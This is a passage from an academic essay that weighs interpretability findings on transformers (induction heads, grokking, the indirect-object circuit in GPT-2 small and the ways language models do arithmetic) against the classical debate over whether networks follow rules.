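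These predictions concern a particular theory of rules; Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine, for example, need not acquire its rules suddenly. But researchers can test all three predictions on transformers, where they can observe the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

### Sudden learning and gradual construction

Induction heads fit the prediction of sudden acquisition fairly well. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Early in training, every language model with more than one layer went through a short period in which it formed induction heads and acquired most of its in-context learning. The researchers measured this learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The change was abrupt enough to leave a visible bump in the training curve. When they altered the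 architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time too.

The network that learned modular addition also improved suddenly. Its accuracy on pairs outside the training data stayed low until around the 10,000th pass, then rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. To study it, Nanda and colleagues tracked two ablations through training, one that kept only the finished circuit's frequencies and one that removed only those.

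The network's performance under both ablations changed smoothly well before the jump. The network first memorised the training examples, then formed the Fourier circuit while the memorised answers were still in place. In the final phase, weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only then, after the circuit had formed, so dating the rule from the jump would place it too late.

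How suddenly a network appears to learn can also depend on a factor that varies by degrees. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers made one head in a small network attend like an induction head throughout training, and varied how strongly it did so. At high strength, the network's error fell steeply from the start. As they reduced the strength towards zero, the error fell more slowly, and eventually the usual delay and abrupt change returned.

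How quickly a system acquires an ability is therefore weak evidence about whether it has a rule. Transformers learn by small adjustments to their weights, as the past-tense network did, but they can still acquire an ability abruptly. The Fourier circuit took thousands of passes to build, which is no reason to think the finished circuit is less of a rule. The slow spread of regular endings in Adam's speech is also weak evidence against a rule, unless one assumes, as Pinker does, that rules arrive all at once.

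### Uniform application

Uniformity is the most important of the three signatures because it is close to what Marcus means by a rule. For the Fourier circuit, Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits with a formula that gives the same scores to every pair of numbers with the same sum, and it explained 95 percent of the variation. The other 5 percent includes any differences between, say, 50 + 40 and 60 + 30, which were nearly always too small to change the answer.

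Induction heads are harder to judge. On random tokens they behave much like a uniform rule, except on poorly trained tokens. But Olsson and colleagues proposed that in large models these heads also complete patterns approximately. The head would find an earlier token similar to the current one and promote something similar to the token that followed it. This would be useful for translation, where the words to match are related rather than identical, but McClelland and Patterson took this sort of sensitivity as evidence against a rule. For large models, the evidence that such matching drives most in-context learning was only correlational.

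The task may explain much of the difference between these circuits and the past-tense network. Most irregular English verbs are partly regular. *Kept* has a changed vowel but still ends in the regular sound, and a network can produce it largely with the connections it uses for regular verbs. A system that kept its rule separate from its handling of irregular verbs could not share connections this way. Where a pattern has no exceptions, as with the English ending *-ing*, McClelland and Patterson say that a network can come very close to a categorical rule. Modular addition and repeated random sequences also have no exceptions, so connectionists would have predicted that a network would look rule-like on them, though they would have called the result an approximation.

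### Separate vulnerability to damage

Yin and Steinhardt's ablation results resemble what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs ability A but spares B, and another does the opposite. The researchers tested how well models performed 19 tasks after seeing ten examples of each. They also used a version of Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Removing function-vector heads seriously impaired task performance but had less effect on the improvement over a text. Removing induction heads did the reverse in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference on the second measure shrank as models got larger.

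Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt performance on the tasks. But when the researchers spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters had about the same effect as removing heads at random. The earlier damage had come mainly from heads that score high on both induction and function-vector measures. McClelland and Patterson make a similar criticism of the studies of brain damage, where an apparent loss of the regular ending turned out to reflect the difficulty of pronouncing the words.

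Yin and Steinhardt's results are compatible with those of Olsson and colleagues, who found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced how much the models' predictions improved over the course of a text. The two teams mostly meant different things by in-context learning. Induction heads can be a separable mechanism for continuing repeated text without being the main mechanism for learning a task from examples.

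In the modular-addition network, separability is most interesting halfway through training, because the finished network can only add and so has no other ability that could survive damage to the circuit. While the Fourier circuit was forming, the network contained both a general procedure and a store of memorised answers, and researchers could remove the procedure's frequencies or keep only those. This is oddly close to the combination of rule and memory that Pinker proposed for English verbs and connectionists rejected. But in the network, the rule could also supply the memorised answers, and the memory eventually disappeared during training.

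### Hard rules on continuous hardware

McClelland and Patterson accepted that someone could build a rule-based model with all the properties they found in people. Its rules would be active to varying degrees, grow stronger with experience and respond to sound and meaning. They wrote that such a model could become "empirically indistinguishable" from a connectionist one, and suggested that its rules might simply summarise what the connections do.

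Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued the opposite, that soft behaviour is compatible with hard rules because behaviour always has several causes. Two or more rules may jointly determine the outcome. Which rule fires may depend on continuous quantities, as in expert systems that weigh probabilities. Noise in the input or the hardware can make the results of a deterministic rule look random. They also attributed resistance to damage to the hardware, since a classical computer can spread each symbol over many physical locations.

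Much of the evidence from transformers fits this reply. An induction head and L10H7 could be two rules with opposite effects on the same logit, and the dilution of attention in long texts could be a hardware limitation, like a calculator's limited number of digits. But the analogy with ordinary computers is imperfect, because a standard transformer has no step that resets its signals to exact values. Voltages in a chip vary, but each logic gate pushes its output back towards 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up. Smolensky's compiled transformers reset their variables in a similar way. In a standard transformer, if a head gives a match 18 percent of its attention, the next layer receives a mixture that comes mostly from other tokens. Softmax does clean up the signal when the gap is large compared with ln(n − 1), so the same head may be close to digital in a paragraph and far from it in a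 long book.

To explain how a rule-based system could fail gracefully, Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that its rules might be active to the degree that their conditions are met. Such rules are very hard to distinguish from soft constraints. If classicists allow them, their disagreement with Smolensky has to be about the representations the rules operate on.

If the rule's condition is strict, sharpening a head's attention in a long text would be a useful experiment. Doubling all the scores widens the gap between the match and the other tokens from 10 to 20, which raises the match's weight among 100,000 tokens from 0.18 to 0.9998. If dilution was the only problem, copying should become reliable again. If the head normally works by blending many partial matches, sharpening should discard information the head uses and make the predictions worse. Veličković and colleagues consider the extreme case,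 in which a trained head gives all its attention to the highest score. They warn that this lowers accuracy, because the wrong item may have that score on larger problems. Their example was finding a maximum, where the top few items can be nearly equal. An exact repeat among random tokens should stand out more clearly, so a failure there would be stronger evidence against the hard-rule account.

Smolensky required the lower-level theory to predict where a rule will fail, and the softmax formula does this for long texts. But a classicist can use the same formula to describe the limits of the hardware, so this doesn't decide the matter. Testing near misses would be more informative. A researcher could keep the text length fixed and replace the earlier *lamp* with *Lamp*, *lantern* and *quartz* in turn. If the rule requires an exact match, the head's attention to the next position should drop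 at once to the level for unrelated tokens, whereas under soft constraints it should decline with similarity. Random sequences contain few near misses, so a high score on the standard induction test fits either account.

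## How much behaviour a circuit covers: indirect objects and arithmetic in language models

An induction head can follow a rule and still account for little of what a language model does with an ordinary sentence. Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs a whole task, finding the indirect object, and to measure how much of the model's behaviour their circuit explains. Addition is another test, because several teams have looked for the method language models use to add and have given different answers.

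### From a repeated name to an answer

GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues propose that the model identifies the names so far (Mary, John, John), removes any that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that remains. This rule involves no grammar, and it finds the indirect object only because these sentences always mention the giver twice.

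The circuit first detects the repetition at the second *John*. Duplicate-token heads there attend to the first *John* and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads provide the same information less directly. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first *John* to the next word, *went*, so the induction heads attend to *went*. Normally this would make them promote *went* as the next word, but here later heads use their output as a signal that *John* is repeated and of where it first appeared.

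The model forms its answer at the last word, *to*, where S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") attend to the second *John* and copy the pointer from it. They pass the pointer to the name-mover heads, which use it in their queries. A name mover attends to names earlier in the sentence and copies whichever name it attends to. The pointer steers it away from *John*, so it gives *Mary* 59 percent of its attention on average and raises *Mary*'s logit. When Wang and colleagues disrupted the signal from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first *John* and less to *Mary*.

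Two results suggest that the circuit has a variable that any name can fill. The researchers passed the vectors of many names through each name mover's output-value matrix. In over 95 percent of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads rely much more on the position of the repeated name than on which name it is. Giving these heads a false position from the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88 percent as much damage as corrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves, while giving them a different name at the same position did less than 8 percent as much.

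Two negative name movers, including the copy-suppression head L10H7, also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Because the model also has backup name movers, ablating all three regular name movers reduced its preference for *Mary* by only 5 percent. Of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues examined, only four normally behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one favours the first *John*, and one seems to copy the subject of the clause. If Davies's causal common factor includes the backups, it includes heads that normally do something else.

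### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues measure success by the logit difference, which here is the logit of *Mary* minus the logit of *John*. It averages 3.56, which makes *Mary* about 35 times as probable as *John*. This measure leaves out every other word the model might produce, and the right name has an average probability of only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7 percent of its indirect-object prompts right. A full account of the behaviour would also have to explain the failures.

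The researchers set three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the full model M, and F(C) the average when they ablate every attention head outside the circuit C.

*Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, or 13 percent of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87 percent of the model's performance. That performance is the average margin between two names in sentences from 15 templates, so the figure does not mean that the circuit covers 87 percent of the behaviour.

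*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful. But if that copy were removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail, while the model could still do the task with the other copy.

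*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone.

The circuit passes the minimality test, though some heads changed the score by little more than 1 percent of the original logit difference. Its completeness is doubtful. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. But when they searched for the most damaging sets one head at a time, they found gaps between the two scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads of several kinds and had no obvious interpretation.

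A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the whole mechanism.

Another gap is that nobody had established what the MLP layers contribute. Wang and colleagues left them running in all their main experiments, so the circuit's 87 percent depends on them. Ablating any one MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The attention heads may carry out the three steps, but only with the MLP layers running.

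### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, except at the positions in the sentence where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues also tried ablating single connections between components, using activations from one other sentence instead of an average, and ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit gave *Mary* a larger lead over *John* than the full model did, and others gave scores below zero, meaning it ranked *John* above *Mary*.

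Even the best-motivated test does not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so Miller and colleagues think ablating the other connections, position by position, matches the description best. The median score on that test was well over 100 percent.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5, or 80 percent. Dividing for each sentence first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average 125 percent. Wang and colleagues used the first method for their circuit, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives it much higher scores.

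Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model hardly preferred either name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. This is a bigger problem for counting the circuit as a rule than the disagreement between methods, because a causal common factor should explain each case that falls under the rule. An average can look right when errors in opposite directions cancel.

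The methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they test different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are *x*. One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems to lie outside the circuit, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program, so the connection seems to belong.

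Similarly, zeroing the outputs of components in GPT-2 small would test for whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while replacing them with their averages over similar sentences tests only how it chooses between names. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". The proposed rule therefore describes how the model chooses one name over another in a sentence that already calls for a name.

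### Sentences that repeat both names

Griffiths and colleagues say in passing that the indirect-object circuit breaks under small syntactic variations, but give no data or source. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on a different kind of variation and concluded that it generalises surprisingly well.

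They inserted the words "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that both names occur twice. The rule has no answer here, because removing every repeated name leaves nobody. In another version, *Mary* occurs three times and *John* twice, so a rule that removed the most repeated name would choose *John*. The model still tends to prefer *Mary*, as the average logit differences show:

| Times *Mary* occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
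|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the full model on the new sentences because of how the researchers tested it. They isolated the circuit by ablating every connection outside it. Only *John* was repeated in the original sentences, so the circuit had a path for detecting the second *John* but none for detecting the second *Mary*. After the ablation, it therefore detected only the repetition of *John* and suppressed only that name, which was the wrong answer.

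Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits that the model uses on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for each extra *Mary*. These extended circuits achieved a little under 80 percent of the full model's logit difference. In the full model, several heads attend about equally to the repeats of both names, while two of the S-inhibition heads still strongly favour *John*. The model also does better when *Mary* comes first, and one previous-token head mostly attends to whichever name comes first.

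The new sentences change who is repeated but not the grammar of the final clause, so these results don't refute Griffiths and colleagues. Testing their claim would require sentences such as "It was John who gave a drink to". The results also don't show that the proposed rule generalises. The heads continue to work in sentences where the rule gives no answer, so the rule must be a special case of what they do.

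A better description might be that the circuit suppresses every repeated name, though not equally, and the model favours the less suppressed name. This gives the same answer as the original rule when one name is repeated, but when both are, the answer depends on how strongly each is suppressed. The full model's preference for *Mary* falls from 3.48 to 2.12 to 1.23 as her name occurs more often, the gradual weakening that Smolensky would expect of soft constraints. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they repeated the right name, which raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Repeating the wrong name once more instead lowered the share from 0.7 to 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

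A classicist can reply that "suppress any repeated name" is a rule, and that two applications of it conflict here. This seems fair for the heads that detect repetition, since they do much the same thing for either name. But the classicist then gives up the rule that the circuit was supposed to implement. "Name the person who has not been repeated" describes the answers only under favourable conditions, and the heads follow at best a narrower rule about where to attend.

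### Many heuristics for arithmetic

The small network learned only modular addition, so its circuit could specialise in that operation, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do arithmetic. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", where each number is a single token and the model must answer without writing out any steps.

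Patching single components revealed a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 96 percent across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, in each of these MLP layers were enough for correct answers. Roughly 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

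Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the top neurons to patterns of this kind, counting a match when the overlap in prompts exceeded 60 percent. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Given 226 − 68, many of these neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest, though no single neuron computes the answer.

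They tested this by ablating all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. This fits their account, in which each answer depends on several heuristics. They also examined why the model fails. Slightly more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

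By Davies's test, a model that adds with a bag of heuristics has many overlapping rules of thumb and no tacit rule of addition, because no one mechanism handles every sum. Because each neuron helps with many problems, the heuristics aren't a list either, and so match neither of Evans's two structures. Pinker and Prince might have compared the bag of heuristics to the past-tense network, where general behaviour also came from many small influences.

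### Addition on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and described one algorithm for addition instead of many heuristics. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

They found that the models represent a number on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The line represents the number's size. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so all numbers ending in 6, for example, share one point on the circle of period 10. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's activation for a number with the nine-part formula for its helix, they recovered about 86 percent of the effect of patching in the real activation. They propose that the model then uses a version of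 the Clock method from modular addition to rotate the two numbers' helices into a helix for the sum.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads together had 84 percent of the effect of all 448. Replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of the performance.

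A model that relied on these circles should be more likely to miss by 10 than by 1. If the four circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by 10 would score 3.81, and an answer off by 1 would score 1.12. The answer off by 10 scores so high because numbers that differ by 10 share a point on three of the four circles. Numbers that differ by 100, such as 95 and 195, share a point on all four, so only the line separates them.

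The two studies overlap more than their titles suggest, because a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to results ending in 5 follows a wave of period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they allow that the Clock method might be one of several in use. The helix for the sum was also less important in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their models. So there is good evidence that language models represent numbers as waves, but weaker evidence that a single operation on those waves produces the sum.

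### A method the model does not report

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its MLP layers with a substitute network of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced how features influenced one another on a given prompt, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

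For 36 + 59, researchers found two paths working side by side in the model. An approximate path combined "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92", while another combined "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together, the two paths gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers recomputed the graph for the prompt that asked for the sum in words and found the same two paths, with no sign of the carrying that the model went on to describe.

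Claude 3.5 Haiku stated a rule for addition that it had apparently not followed, although some form of that rule must be in its weights. English speakers do the reverse with the past tense, following a pattern they can't state. Lindsey and colleagues explain the model's mismatch by how it learned each ability. It learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, whereas training shaped its way of adding directly. A model's own description is therefore poor evidence of which rule it is using.

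The last-digit path depends on a lookup table, which Marcus would not call a rule. But addition as taught in school also uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, which weakens this objection. Each entry in the model's table also covers many cases, because it ignores the tens digits.

The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, a column of rising costs, and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. One internal feature thus helps to explain answers in very different texts, as Davies requires of a common factor, though it covers only one small step of addition.

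### Longer numbers and newer models

A model can add two small numbers using heuristics. Longer numbers are a better test of carrying, especially since language models usually write the leftmost digit first. To get that digit right, a model has to anticipate any carry from the digits it has not yet written.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is

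14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6, and the full answer is 651.

School arithmetic needs only the carried 1, but the model's activations varied smoothly with the potential. Its errors were typically off by one and clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the model's estimate of the potential. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, it would push a potential of 0.98 past the threshold of 1 about a third of the time, producing a false carry, but would almost never do this to a potential of 0.5. They conclude that the representation is "not purely symbolic".

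This comes close to what Smolensky asked for, a lower-level account that predicts where the rule fails. But much of the evidence comes from classifiers and maps of the final layer's activations. These show that the information is present, but not that the model rounds it to get its digits.

The errors of larger models are consistent with this account. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error explained 87.9 percent of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first was shifting one number relative to the other. The second was carrying when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10. These columns are the closest to the carry threshold,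 with potentials just below and just above 1.

The carrying errors seemed largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.01 and n = 20, this is about 82 percent. Noisy rounding would produce this pattern, but so would a strict carrying rule on unreliable hardware. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to decide between Smolensky and the classicists.

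GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which is harder to reconcile with a rule of addition. Its tokeniser splits numbers into tokens of three digits, starting from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in a shorter token. A rule for adding digits would not depend on this grouping, though a classicist could say the errors come from the step that lines the digits up.

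When a model shows its working and writes "carry 1", the carry becomes a token that later steps can attend to, much like the symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine writes on its tape. The school method may then guide the model, even if it doesn't when the model answers without written working. Researchers can test this by altering the written carry and checking whether the next digit changes to match. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses an experiment of this kind, varying the incoming carry in four-digit sums while keeping the rest of the arithmetic fixed.

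### When partial coverage is enough

None of these circuits accounts for everything its model does, but a rule can have a limited domain, just as the rule for English plurals doesn't cover verbs. The Fourier circuit's mechanism limits it to the numbers from 0 to 112, while the limit on the indirect-object rule came from the researchers' templates, which repeated only one name. The same heads still worked outside that limit, but in a way the rule did not describe.

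Selecting prompts can also make a description look better than it is. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their patching experiments only on sums that the model got right, which excluded nearly a quarter of the sums for Pythia. Nikankin and colleagues also built their circuit from correct answers. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but all correct methods of addition give the same answers, so errors are often more useful for telling the methods apart. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The two paths for 36 + 59 are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add this way, but not that it usually does.

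A description that fits only the prompts chosen to support it may not describe the mechanism, just as fitting everything the schoolboys said did not show which of Quine's two grammars they followed. To show that it does, researchers would have to use it to predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones, to prompts they had not selected. The accounts of addition predict different errors. Reliance on the helix's circles should produce errors of 10, and noisy rounding should produce errors of 1 in the digit next to a close carry. For indirect objects, researchers could test a sentence with a third person whose name occurs only once. The original rule would leave two names to choose from, and an account of the heads should predict which one the model prefers.
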